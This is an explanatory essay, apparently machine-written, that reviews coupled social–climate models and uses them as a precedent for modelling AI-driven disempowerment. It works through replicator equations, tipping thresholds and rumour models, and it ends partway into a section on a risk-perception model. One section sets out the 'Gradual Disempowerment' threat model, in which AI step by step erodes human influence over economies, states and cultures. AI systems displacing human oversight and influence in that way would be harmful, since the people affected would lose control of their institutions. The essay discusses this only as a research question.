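# Coupled social–climate models as a precedent for modelling AI-driven disempowerment

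## Background: fixed emissions paths, social feedback and the question about AI

A coupled social–climate model is a computer model in which climate change alters what people think or do, their behaviour alters greenhouse gas emissions, and emissions alter the climate. Research groups have built such models since about 2018 because the large models behind official projections leave out the effect of climate change on what people think or do. Most of the coupled models are small. They are also relevant to artificial intelligence, which some researchers fear could reduce human influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time, with the loss in each speeding up the loss in the others. A model of that process would have to combine opinion, politics and an economy in one system, and climate researchers have already tried something close to this.

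### How climate projections normally work

In a standard climate projection, researchers first specify how much carbon dioxide, methane and other gases humanity will emit each year until 2100. A climate model then uses these emissions to compute temperature, rainfall and other variables. The results cannot change the emissions, which follow the same path even if the simulated world warms by four degrees and its harvests fail. Modellers call a quantity exogenous if they supply it from outside the model, as they do with emissions here, and endogenous if the model computes it.

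Climate modellers draw their emissions paths from a small shared set. Around 2011 an international group of modellers published four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), numbered 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The numbers stand for radiative forcing in 2100, roughly the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity traps near the Earth's surface. The RCPs described the atmosphere but not the society that would produce it. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) added five storylines about population, education, economic growth and technology, ranging from a turn to sustainability (SSP1) to fast growth on fossil fuels (SSP5). The storylines contain no new climate policy. Researchers turn them into emissions with an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy use and the climate, and add as much policy as it takes to reach a chosen forcing level. "SSP2-4.5"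 therefore means a middle-of-the-road society with enough climate policy to reach a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100.

The choice among these paths strongly affects projected warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used five of them in its 2021 report. Its best estimates of warming for the last two decades of the century ranged from 1.4°C on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest. On one path, SSP2-4.5, uncertainty about the climate itself gave a range of about 2.1 to 3.5°C, less than half as wide. Moore (2022), in *How to model society's response to climate change*, likewise says that differences between emissions paths have a larger effect than natural variability and gaps in climate physics combined. Yet the IPCC gave no probabilities for the paths. Fixed emissions paths are still common. *Tipping to Climate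 Action* (2025), which presents a newer coupled model, describes many climate models, including the IPCC's, as relying on fixed human behaviour.

### The case for fixing the path in advance

Modellers have good reasons for working like this, and the critics do not always give them their due.

A fixed emissions path isolates the physics. When dozens of climate models run on identical emissions, any disagreement between their results comes from how they represent clouds, oceans and ice, so researchers can look for the cause there. If each model also had its own simulated voters, researchers couldn't tell whether a warmer result came from the clouds or the voters. If society takes an unexpected turn, researchers can also drop the path that no longer fits without invalidating what they found about how those emissions would affect the climate.

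Scenarios also leave the decision to policymakers, because each one supplies the "if" in an "if–then" statement. A minister who wants to know what a rapid coal phase-out would achieve needs to compare the world with it and the world without it. A model that computed the minister's decision would predict something the minister had not asked about, and could make a political choice look like a fact of nature.

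The most fundamental reason scientists publish a set of conditional emissions paths is that a prediction of human behaviour, unlike a prediction of rainfall, can change what it predicts. If governments read in an IPCC report that the world will warm by 4°C, they may legislate to cut emissions, and the forecast then fails because people believed it. If they read that social pressure will take care of the problem, they may do less. Publishing conditional paths lets scientists avoid claiming to know how people will respond to the forecast.

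Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021), who argue for changing the models in *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, also warn that large changes can make it hard to see which factors drive a model's output. They think reform is worth the trouble only where it helps someone make a decision.

### The reply: society's response may decide the outcome

Beckage, Lacasse and colleagues (2020), in *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, make the opposing case partly through history. Early global climate models covered only the atmosphere. Researchers coupled the ocean to it in 1969 and added land vegetation from the 1980s, each time replacing a fixed boundary condition with something the model computed. Today's models can compute how oceans and forests take up carbon as conditions change. Human emissions are the reason for this modelling, but they still enter the models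 as "static, external projections".

Some integrated assessment models do include economic feedback, as Beckage and colleagues point out. In the DICE model (Dynamic Integrated Climate–Economy), warming damages the economy, and the model weighs that damage against the cost of cutting emissions. Other studies have modelled how warming increases demand for air conditioning, which raises emissions, or improves plant growth and so provides more biofuel, which lowers them. These models leave out any influence on people's behaviour that does not act through prices, such as fear after a flood, the wish to do as the neighbours do, loyalty to a party, or habit.

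Peng and colleagues argue that integrated assessment models leave out politics. The models were built around agents who maximise benefits to a country or to society as a whole, but real politicians answer to constituents. The French government's planned fuel-tax increase of 2018 helped set off protests that made it back down. Politicians elsewhere have since moved away from carbon taxes towards regulations such as fuel-economy standards, whose costs voters notice less. Politics can also speed up decarbonisation. Subsidies for wind and solar power lowered costs and created industries with an interest in further support. A model that represents policy as a single optimal carbon price misses both effects.

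They list eight political factors that modellers could feasibly add, including public opinion and confidence in political institutions. The others include investors' access to capital, the interest groups that a given policy mobilises, the power of owners of fossil-fuel plants, trade policy and the competence of governments. An opinion module, the part of a larger model that computes how opinions or norms in a population change, therefore covers a modest share of what determines whether warming leads to lower emissions.

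Beckage and colleagues say that early coupled models showed social uncertainty could be as large as uncertainty in the physical climate. They acknowledge that the evidence was thin. One of the main results came from a model that joined a single psychological theory to a highly simplified climate model and treated the entire human population as one uniform group. They also expect social models to disagree with one another more than climate models do, so they propose running many side by side. Their argument establishes that leaving out social feedback could matter, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

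Social feedback could either reduce emissions or delay cuts. In an interview with the University of Vermont about a later model, Beckage said that social feedback will limit emissions and warming, and that fixed pathways fail to reflect this. The 2020 essay is more cautious. It notes that entrenched beliefs and industries delay action long after the damage is visible, and that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide) might make people feel less need to cut emissions. People also interpret the same heatwave differently depending on what they already believed. In *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022) therefore divide the human response to climate change into cognition (how people process what they learn about the climate), contagion (how beliefs and behaviour spread between people)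 and response (what people then do). Bias or habituation can weaken the feedback at the cognition stage, before any policy is considered.

Much of the dispute over fixed emissions paths comes from their users' different needs. A fixed path is the right tool for a negotiator choosing between targets, who can influence emissions, or for a physicist comparing cloud schemes. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot control global emissions, so they need to know which paths are likely. Moore makes this point about people who plan adaptation, who receive a set of possible futures with no indication of which are likely. If modellers do not forecast society, these planners have to do so with less information.

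This reply only partly answers the objection about self-defeating forecasts. A coupled model can include people's reactions to weather, prices and each other, but not easily their reaction to the model's own publication. That is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know the carbon price in 2060. It is much less serious for a researcher who simulates many possible responses to find which assumptions lead to high warming and which to mild warming.

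### Warming under current policies

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the nearest thing to an official estimate of future warming with which results from coupled models can be compared. Its Emissions Gap Report for 2026, published on 21 October, projects warming of 2.8°C above the pre-industrial level by 2100 if governments keep to current policies, and 2.6°C if they deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, gives 2.1°C for the most optimistic case, in which every country also meets its net-zero target.

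Rogelj says current policies keep warming *below* 2.8°C. UNEP customarily quotes a level that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying under, so a middle estimate from the same evidence would be somewhat lower. This matters when comparing UNEP's figure with a model's median or most common result. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a research consortium outside the UN, gives 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The two figures are not fully independent, since UNEP drew on the Tracker's data from the year before.

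Small changes in these figures deserve little weight. UNEP's current-policy figure fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributed some of the improvement in its projections to changes in method. The Tracker's latest rise, from 2.6 to 2.7°C, comes mostly from updated historical data and refined projections.

The 2.8°C estimate is a fixed-path calculation that holds today's policies constant. A coupled model in which worried voters obtain stricter policy should project less warming than that, and one in which a backlash undoes existing policy should project more. The difference shows how much social change the modeller has assumed beyond what governments have already done. It doesn't by itself count for or against the model.

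Governments and industries have already done a considerable amount to limit warming. Moore uses a baseline without climate policy that reaches 3.9°C by 2100, more than a degree above UNEP's figure. UNEP's executive summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), notes that since the Paris Agreement of 2015 solar and wind power have repeatedly exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and that climate policies have had real effects on emissions. This supports the critics' view that behaviour and policy change the emissions path. It does not show how much of the change came from public concern and how much from cheap solar panels, and the two may have reinforced each other.

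The same summary gives an example of a path that society failed to follow. UNEP's earlier scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C had emissions falling from 2020. They did not fall, so UNEP now uses a scenario in which cuts begin in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it comes down again. This change reduces the 2035 gap between countries' pledges and the scenario from 25 billion tonnes of emissions to 16 billion. Rogelj warns readers not to mistake the smaller gap for progress, because the benchmark got worse. Replacing a scenario when its condition fails is arguably how the method is meant to work, but analysts could not have used the method in 2020 to estimate how likely the condition was to hold.

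### One loop and its vocabulary

Most of the concepts needed to follow coupled models fit into one loop. As the planet warms, more people become concerned, and their concern leads to mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions. These cuts make later warming smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The global temperature, the share of people who are concerned, and the yearly emissions describe this system at any given time. These numbers are called state variables. A model consists of state variables and rules for how each one changes in response to the others.

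If a model's rules let emissions affect temperature but not the reverse, the coupling is one-way. Arnott (2022), in *Putting humans into climate models*, observes that standard models show clearly how people are changing the climate but give only a limited view of how the climate is changing people. Adding rules by which temperature affects concern and concern affects emissions makes the coupling two-way.

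The loop is a balancing feedback because it counteracts the change that set it off, whereas a reinforcing feedback amplifies the change. For example, heat leads people to use more electricity for air conditioning, some of it from coal, and the emissions add to the heat. Conformity is also a reinforcing feedback, because each new supporter of climate policy makes support look more normal and brings in others. Reinforcing feedbacks can amplify change in either direction, so conformity can spread indifference just as well as support.

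A feedback loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links in which a rise in one thing causes a fall in the next, and reinforcing if that number is even. If warming raises concern, concern raises mitigation, and mitigation lowers warming, there is one such link, so the loop is balancing. But if hotter decades left people poorer and so preoccupied with the cost of living that they cared less about the climate, warming would lower concern. The loop would then have two such links and be reinforcing. Both versions have the same variables and arrows, so only evidence about how people respond to warming can show which is right.

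Some arithmetic shows what hangs on the strength of the response. UNEP reckons, in the summary on Desdemona Despair, that every five years of emissions at the current level add around 0.1°C to peak warming, or about 0.02°C a year. With emissions fixed at that level, the 75 years from 2025 to 2100 add 1.5°C. For a two-way version, let *T* be the warming since 2025 and let society remove a fraction *k* of today's emissions for each further degree. Temperature then rises each year by

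0.02 × (1 − *kT*)

and after *t* years the extra warming is

*T* = (1 − e^(−0.02*kt*)) / *k*.

| Response *k* (share of today's emissions removed per extra degree) | Extra warming, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (warming raises emissions) | 1.7°C |
| 0 (fixed path) | 1.5°C |
| 0.1 | 1.4°C |
| 0.5 | 1.1°C |
| 1 | 0.8°C |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The calculation leaves out other gases, economic growth and every delay between alarm and action, but it shows two features of the real models. The first is that this kind of balancing loop can slow warming but not reverse it, because carbon dioxide accumulates. A society that responds only after it sees damage has therefore already locked in much of that damage. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after the peak in UNEP's new scenario would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

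The two-way version calculates emissions within the model, but the modeller still has to choose *k*, and across the values in the table that choice changes the result by nearly a degree. Coupling therefore replaces an assumption about emissions with an assumption about how strongly people respond. This is an improvement if researchers can measure the response, but otherwise the result still depends on a guess, which is now harder to notice.

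### The same structure in a claim about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and participation. It argues that AI could remove this dependence step by step until people suffer disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over all three. Harm in one domain would worsen the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to shape policy and public opinion in ways that increase their profits further. The argument depends on these links, so it is a claim about a coupled system. A study of AI and jobs that holds politics constant treats the political response as exogenous, just as a climate projection treats emissions, and so cannot show whether voters would step in to protect their position or would lose the means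 to do so. The natural objection is that the state can restrain the market and culture can restrain the state, which would be a balancing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same links can transmit harm as readily as correction. Their claim also goes a step beyond the climate loop. Warming may make voters more or less concerned, but it doesn't take away their votes, whereas on this account AI would erode the influence through which people might respond. In the arithmetic above, *k* would then itself be a state variable that falls over time.

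## The simplest models: one equation for opinion joined to a carbon cycle

The worked loop in the previous section represented the strength of society's response with one number, *k*, which the modeller had to choose. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* (Bury, Bauch and Anand, 2019) instead models a population whose members copy one another. The opinion part of the model is a single equation, which other researchers have since joined to models of a forest, a climate with its own tipping point, and the world economy. Much of what these models produce can be worked out from that equation without running a simulation.

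### Two payoffs and a rule for copying

Bury and colleagues divide people into mitigators, who accept the cost of cutting their emissions, and non-mitigators, who don't. The state variable *x* is the share of mitigators. Each group has a payoff, a number that measures how attractive its behaviour is:

payoff to mitigators = −α + *ch* + δ*x*

payoff to non-mitigators = −γ − *h* + δ(1 − *x*)

Here α is the cost of mitigating, such as the price of solar panels, and γ is a cost to people who keep emitting, such as a carbon tax. The perceived cost of warming is *h*, and *c* sets how far that cost also counts in favour of mitigating. The strength of social norms is δ. Each group gets a bonus in proportion to its size, so norms favour whichever behaviour is more common.

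People then compare notes. Each person samples others at a rate κ, the social learning rate. Someone who meets a person with a higher payoff switches to that person's behaviour, with a probability proportional to the difference. A non-mitigator meets mitigators at the rate κ*x*, and non-mitigators make up 1 − *x* of the population, so the flow between the groups is κ*x*(1 − *x*) times the payoff difference. Subtracting one payoff from the other, and writing β for α − γ and *f* for (*c* + 1)*h*, gives

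d*x*/d*t* = κ*x*(1 − *x*)[−β + *f*(*T*) + δ(2*x* − 1)]

This is a replicator equation, a form used in evolutionary game theory. The bracket gives the net advantage of mitigating, which is the motive *f* created by warming, minus the net cost β, plus or minus the pressure to follow the majority. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because few people then meet someone with a different behaviour to copy.

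The payoffs have no units, and the equation stays the same if a modeller halves κ and doubles β, *f* and δ. A survey of how often people discuss the climate therefore cannot determine κ unless something else sets the scale of the payoffs.

The equation also makes the strong assumption that warming lowers the payoff of non-mitigators only. Shu and Fu (2023), in *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics*, class climate change as a public goods game, in which everybody gains from a contribution whether or not they made it. A household that insulates its roof suffers the same heatwaves as the household next door. Since nobody can escape the damage through their own mitigation, *f* has to stand for fear, guilt or a sense of duty. The model omits the temptation to leave the effort to others, which many economists would put at the centre of the problem.

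### The share at which mitigation takes off

Mitigation spreads when the bracket is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Setting it to zero and solving for *x* gives the share at which the direction changes:

*x*\* = (β + δ − *f*) / (2δ)

With β = δ = 1, the threshold *x*\* is 0.75 when *f* is 0.5, so mitigation dies out unless three-quarters of people already practise it. When *f* is 1.5, a quarter is enough. When *f* is 2, the threshold is zero, so even a few mitigators will eventually convert everyone.

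The threshold is an unstable balance. A population slightly above it drifts up to full mitigation, and one slightly below drifts down to none. Van den Berghe's master's thesis, *Atmospheric temperature and public support for climate policy* (2026), confirms this with the equation attached to an economic model. The threshold exists only while *f* is within δ of β. Outside that range, one behaviour wins from any starting point. The equation has no stable state between full mitigation and none, so support can pass through 60 per cent but cannot settle there. Van den Berghe regards this as a limitation and suspects that real societies have more than two stable outcomes. The crude division into two camps may matter less for temperature, since *When Simple is Enough, Binary Models Capture Social Complexity* (2025) reports that a version with 100 opinion levels gives closely similar results.

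Whether the change happens and how long it takes are separate questions. If norms have no force (δ = 0) and mitigating has a constant advantage of 1, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = κ*x*(1 − *x*), the logistic equation familiar from epidemics. *x* then takes ln(19)/κ, or about 2.94/κ, to grow from 5 to 50 per cent.

| Social learning rate κ (per year) | Years from 5% to 50% mitigators |
|---|---|
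| 0.02 | 147 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 15 |

Bury and colleagues use the rates 0.02 and 0.2 as bounds. Time is proportional to 1/κ, so halving κ from 0.1 adds 29 years, whereas doubling it saves only 15.

### How temperature enters, and how emissions leave

Bury and colleagues assume that the perceived cost of warming follows an S-shaped curve:

*f*(*T*) = *f*max / (1 + e^(−ω(*T* − *T*c)))

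Cost is close to zero under mild warming, rises steeply around a critical temperature *T*c and levels off at *f*max. The parameter ω sets the steepness. The shape is meant to reflect how slowly people have responded to warming so far and the expectation that damage will accelerate.

With Shu and Fu's default values (*f*max = 5, ω = 3 and *T*c = 2.5°C), *f* reaches 0.5 at about 1.8°C of warming, 1.5 at 2.2°C and 2 at just under 2.4°C. In the example with β = δ = 1, the share of mitigators needed for take-off therefore falls from three-quarters to zero over about 0.6°C of warming. Changing *T*c by 1°C would shift the whole transition by 1°C, and no survey establishes what value *T*c should have.

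People in the model respond to a forecast and not only to the present. They take the temperature change over the past ten years and extend it in a straight line:

forecast = *T*(now) + (years ahead / 10) × [*T*(now) − *T*(ten years ago)]

Foresight has a large effect in this model. Suppose the world has warmed by 1.4°C, including 0.25°C in the last decade. Someone who extrapolates that trend twenty years ahead expects 1.9°C. On the curve above, that raises *f* from about 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers the tipping share from 91 to 65 per cent.

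The link from opinion back to climate is even simpler. Human emissions are ε(*t*)(1 − *x*), where ε(*t*) is what humanity would emit if nobody mitigated. After 2014 this baseline keeps growing but levels off, along with population and energy demand. People who start mitigating stop emitting immediately. The model leaves out the need to retire power stations or pass laws, and it gives corporations no more weight than anyone else.

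These emissions enter a small published Earth system model that tracks carbon in the atmosphere, the ocean, plants and soil. Photosynthesis and the ocean take carbon out of the air, and the respiration of plants and soil puts it back. Atmospheric carbon dioxide determines how much heat the surface retains. The coupled model has six state variables: the four carbon stocks, temperature and *x*. The physical half is better supported than the social half, since it closely follows the projections of much larger climate models when researchers run it on the standard emissions scenarios.

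### What the simulations found

Bury and colleagues ran the climate part of the model from 1800 to 2014 on historical emissions, then switched on the social equation, starting with 5 per cent of people mitigating. In each comparison they held one social parameter at a low or a high value and drew the rest at random from triangular distributions, which peak at a central value and fall towards a lower and an upper bound. Each ensemble contained 100 runs.

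When the modellers held the share of mitigators fixed, temperature kept rising for at least two centuries. When people in the model could learn, warming peaked at about 2.2°C with very fast learning and 3.5°C with learning on the timescale of a generation, which the modellers consider more realistic. The United Nations' current-policy estimate of 2.8°C for 2100 falls between these peaks, but it is not strictly comparable because a peak can come at any date.

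Mitigation starts late in these runs and then surges. Under the equation, with β = δ = 1, κ = 0.05 and a forecast of 1.5°C, the share of mitigators halves from its initial 5 per cent in under nine years. It begins to grow only once the forecast passes the threshold, and then growth accelerates because each new mitigator is one more person to copy. In an earlier model by Beckage and colleagues, people respond to the climate directly and don't learn from each other, so mitigation follows the severity of the climate more closely.

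In Bury and colleagues' model, stronger norms lengthened the delay by decades and helped very little afterwards. Mitigation can spread from a tiny minority only when *f* exceeds β + δ. With β = 1, raising the norm strength δ from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts that threshold from 1.5 to 2.5, so on the default curve mitigation cannot spread until the forecast reaches 2.5°C rather than 2.2°C. By the time mitigators are in the majority, *f* is rising towards 5 and the norm term adds little. This result depends on the starting point, and the same norms would help from the first day in a society that began with 60 per cent mitigators.

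Reducing the net cost of mitigation by 67 per cent raised the share of mitigators in 2060 from 10 to 90 per cent. The increase reflects timing, because the lower cost brought the surge forward and 2060 then fell after take-off instead of before it. The cost reduction was also large, spanning the full range between the bounds on β, 1.5 and 0.5.

The time horizon mattered as much as any other factor. Peak warming fell by 0.6°C when people looked ten years further ahead than in the baseline, and rose by 1°C when they looked ten years less far ahead. The initial share of mitigators had little influence because this minority shrinks at first whatever its size, and a smaller one takes only somewhat longer to recover.

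Dimming the sun slightly would cool the planet if emissions were fixed, but in the coupled model it raised peak temperature. Slower warming gave people less reason to mitigate, and the extra carbon dioxide caused more warming than the dimming prevented. A brighter sun also raised the peak. The same mechanism would apply to geoengineering if people respond to temperature this way.

Bury and colleagues also looked for the quickest way to reduce peak warming. They plotted peak temperature against the learning rate (κ) and mitigation cost (β) and followed the steepest downward slope. This led them to recommend faster social learning first, for instance through media coverage and public forums, and lower mitigation costs second. Reaching the 2°C region required both. The plot gives only limited support for that order, because the direction of steepest descent depends on the units of the two axes,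 and a step in κ isn't directly comparable to a step in β. A government would need to know whether it can make people talk about the climate twice as often, and how much that would cost.

### How much of the range the modellers put in

Bury and colleagues describe the range of learning rates as "empirically plausible" in their abstract. In the methods section, however, they call the social parameters "more speculative" than the climate ones and give them wide bounds for that reason. They say that they aim for qualitative insight and that the model has limited predictive power.

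The guarded description is better, because one stated objective was for the model to reproduce the established scenarios, which range from under 2°C to about 4°C of warming by 2100. It does so at the extremes of the social parameters. With fast learning, weak norms, low mitigation costs and a 50-year horizon, warming stays below 2°C. With κ = 0.02, β = δ = 1.5, *f*max = 4 and 1 per cent of people mitigating at the start, mitigation doesn't spread at all within the simulated period. Even with *f* at its maximum, the share of people mitigating would take about 170 years to grow from 1 per cent to half. The range of outcomes is therefore not independent evidence of how uncertain the future is, but it does show that learning speed alone can change warming by more than a degree.

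The bounds also make eventual mitigation an assumption of the model rather than a finding. The highest values of β and δ add up to 3 and the lowest *f*max is 4, so if the planet gets hot enough, *f* always rises above β + δ and mitigation wins, though possibly disastrously late. Bury and colleagues justify the size of *f* by arguing that preventing climate change costs far less than suffering it. That argument concerns the interests of humanity as a whole, and it doesn't follow that individuals perceive the costs in that proportion.

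The simplest models also assume that everyone meets everyone else and has the same payoffs. Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (2025) models five world regions, and *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) models rich and poor people who prefer to interact within their own group.

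### A climate with its own tipping point

The carbon cycle in the 2019 model responds smoothly to warming. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points*, added an abrupt source of carbon to represent processes such as forest fires and the saturation of the ocean. The extra release is

*R*max / (1 + e^(−5(*T* − threshold)))

which stays near zero below the threshold and jumps to *R*max above it. (The printed equation lacks the minus sign, without which the release would shut down as the planet warmed.) They varied *R*max from 0 to 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, the upper end being roughly half of what humanity emits now, and set the threshold at 2°C in a high-risk case and 3°C in a low-risk case.

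They ran each simulation to 2200 with and without the release and measured the gap between the two temperature curves. The gap depended heavily on learning speed and only slightly on mitigation cost and norms. When people learned fast enough, they cut emissions before the temperature reached the threshold, so the release never started. With the 2°C threshold, the curves separated around 2060 in the worst cases, and other combinations of learning rate and release strength delayed this by up to 120 years. With the 3°C threshold, they separated around 2120 in the worst cases, and the delay was up to 60 years.

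For a given *R*max, the gap was largest at an intermediate learning rate and smaller on both sides. Slow learning isn't safer, though, because peak temperature fell as κ rose. The gap measures only the warming that the release adds to a run that may already be very hot. The paper is unclear about which learning rates lead to tipping. It states that learning above some rate prevents tipping, but in its example, with a 3°C threshold, tipping occurs only when κ is *above* 0.03.

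Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues found a second kind of interaction when they raised δ to 3. Norms that strong trap a society in inaction, because mitigation can spread from almost nothing only if *f* exceeds β + 3. A sudden release of carbon can raise the temperature, and *f* with it, enough to tip the population to full mitigation, but by then the disaster people might have prevented has begun. Since *f* cannot exceed 5 in their model, this tipping can happen only if β is below 2. (Their main text reverses the stability conditions, but the supplement states them correctly.)

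Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues use a cost curve that makes a response more likely. Its midpoint is 1.5°C, and people react to the current temperature rather than a forecast. With β = δ = 1, mitigation would then start to spread from nothing at just under 1.4°C. Van den Berghe quotes a measured figure of 1.43°C for 2025, so on those settings the spread should be starting about now. On the curve with a midpoint of 2.5°C, it would not start until the forecast temperature was a full degree above that threshold.

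Their sensitivity test also casts doubt on a common claim about these models, that social factors matter as much as physical ones. Bury and colleagues found social parameters near the top of the ranking when they let κ vary tenfold. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues changed every parameter by 5 per cent and found that the brightness of the sun, the initial temperature, the reflectivity of the Earth's surface and humidity had the largest effects. Neither ranking is wrong, but the wide range represents uncertainty more fairly, because physicists know the sun's output far more precisely than 5 per cent and nobody knows κ to within 5 per cent. However, a ranking based on such wide ranges reflects the modellers' ignorance about society at least as much as society's influence on the climate.

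### A forest, and a motive that fades

Shu and Fu joined the opinion equation to a model of the Amazon forest. Their climate state variable is forest cover, *v*, which grows at a rate that depends on temperature and declines through disturbance. Bare ground is 5°C warmer than full forest, so losing trees heats the area and can slow further growth. People affect the forest through its growth rate, which Shu and Fu multiply by 0.2 + 0.4*x*. Full mitigation therefore makes the forest grow three times as fast as no mitigation. The background temperature is exogenous, so mitigation does not change it.

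Over 200 simulated years, the simulations had four main outcomes. In "Green" runs everyone mitigates and forest covers 70 to 80 per cent of the land. In "Barren" runs nobody mitigates and the forest dies. In "Brown" runs everyone mitigates but the forest still dies, because mitigation started too late or the background temperature was too high. In the rare "Swing" runs the share of mitigators keeps oscillating, in some cases between almost nobody and almost everybody. In a few runs with favourable temperatures, a thin forest covering about a fifth of the land survived without any mitigators.

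The oscillations probably owe something to a small change in the forecast. Bury and colleagues add the recent trend to the current temperature. Shu and Fu use the trend alone, so people respond to warming only while it is happening. If the temperature stabilises, at whatever level, *f* drops to its minimum. The tipping share in their model is then

*x*\* = 1 − 2.5 / (1 + e^(3*T*c))

which for *T*c = 2.5°C comes to 0.9986. Unless 99.86 per cent of people are already mitigating when the temperature settles, mitigation unravels. Success removes the reason for the effort. Real publics may well behave a little like this, getting used to a hotter normal or losing interest in a problem that has stopped growing, but the completeness of the effect comes from leaving out one term.

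The speed of social learning, κ, also contributes. Shu and Fu leave κ out of the equation, which amounts to setting it at 1 per year, five times the upper bound in the 2019 paper. At that rate, a payoff advantage of 1 takes a population from 5 to 50 per cent mitigators in three years. Bury and colleagues thought it implausible that a whole population could change its behaviour within five years. The review *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that in models of people harvesting a resource, fast social learning tends to destabilise the system and cause oscillations in both the people and the resource. So the advice to speed up learning, which comes from the carbon-cycle versions, doesn't apply to every coupled system. Faster copying moves people sooner towards whichever behaviour currently has the higher payoff. In van den Berghe's test of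 κ in the opinion equation alone, the perceived costs of mitigation and of warming cancelled out and norms pulled people towards the non-mitigating majority, so a higher κ made support collapse faster.

### Rumours in place of payoffs

*Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* (Satheesh Kumar, Bauch and Anand, 2025) replaces the replicator equation with a model of climate denial as a contagion. People start out susceptible, meaning they have not yet heard the rumour that climate change is unreal or harmless. When they hear it, they hesitate, then become either believers, who pass it on, or rejectors, who cut their emissions and don't pass it on. Both can later forget the rumour and become susceptible again. Rumours spread between individuals and through groups such as those on social media. The climate affects this process only through the probability of believing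 the rumour, which falls exponentially as temperature rises.

In the baseline run, about 80 per cent of people end up as rejectors. Warming then depends mostly on Ψ, which measures how strongly rejectors cut emissions. At Ψ = 11, warming stays under 1.5°C. At Ψ = 1, it passes 1.5°C and returns to that goal some 200 years later than it otherwise would. At Ψ = 0.1, it passes 2°C and has not begun to fall by 2300. Satheesh Kumar and colleagues conclude that acknowledging climate change is not enough without effective action.

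That advice is sensible, but the model's equation for emissions made it almost inevitable. Emissions equal the 2021 level multiplied by e^(−Ψ × share of rejectors). With 80 per cent rejectors, emissions fall by more than 99.9 per cent when Ψ = 11, by 55 per cent when Ψ = 1 and by 8 per cent when Ψ = 0.1. Changes in how a rumour spreads were bound to look small beside differences of that size.

Oddly, more groups, larger groups and more messages per group all lowered temperature, even though the groups spread climate denial. When group messaging was heavy, reducing people's individual contacts made almost no difference. Messaging lowers temperature because susceptible people start out doing nothing about the climate, and they can come to worry about it only by hearing the rumour and rejecting it. Most who hear it do reject it, because the planet is warming. If the model included concerned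 people from the start and rumours could win them over, more messaging might well raise temperature. The safer finding is that group messages can outweigh one-to-one contact. That finding concerns how fast a contagion spreads, and is little evidence of whether it raises or lowers temperature.

### A minority that does not give up

In the replicator equation, a small group of mitigators gradually disappears while warming is mild. *Tipping to Climate Action* instead assumes that a fixed share of people always speaks up for climate action, whatever others do. Everyone else remembers the last few opinions they heard and repeats the more common one. If the committed share is below a critical size, the convention of inaction survives among the rest, but above that size the whole population comes to support climate action.

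A short calculation shows how small the critical group can be. If people remember three opinions, the chance that at least two of them favour action is 3*r*² − 2*r*³, where *r* is the share of all talk that favours it. With a committed share *C*, the talk settles where

*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³)

This equation has a solution other than full consensus only if *C* is at most one ninth. A committed minority of about 11 per cent could therefore change the views of the other 89 per cent, even if the weather had no effect on opinion.

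The model assumes that opinion settles instantly, because opinions change faster than the climate. This removes the learning rate, the parameter that mattered most in Bury and colleagues' model. Emissions are a weighted average of the lowest and highest standard scenarios, with *r* as the weight, so they cannot fall outside the range between the two. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, who built the model, chose parameters so that the convention of inaction would collapse in about half of their runs, and they describe the results as qualitative. They found that the date of the collapse strongly affects later temperature, as it does in the replicator models. But the two approaches make different predictions for the next decade of a campaign with 5 per cent support. In the replicator models, supporters drift away until the heat brings people back, whereas in this model they stay until a few more recruits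 or a bad enough summer tips opinion their way.

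## A model of risk perception joined to a policy climate simulator

*Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage, Gross and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which people change their behaviour because of the weather, rather than largely because of other people, as in the models described so far. Its physical half is C-ROADS (Climate Rapid Overview and Decision Support), an existing simulator that calculates temperatures from emissions and lets users compare climate policies. Its opinion module represents the psychological steps by which a hot summer leads to a change in emissions.

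The steps come from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. It holds that people's intentions predict what they do, and that intentions depend on three things: attitude (how good or bad a person thinks the behaviour is), perceived social norm (how common and approved they believe it is) and perceived behavioural control (how easy they think it would be for them). A homeowner may admire solar panels and see them on every roof in the street, but still not buy any because they think they can't afford the deposit.

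### One turn of the loop

C-ROADS supplies the global temperature for each year. The module converts it into an expected number of extreme heat events, which rises as the planet warms above its 2010 temperature, and then draws the actual number at random. Warming therefore increases both the average number of extreme events and their variation from year to year.

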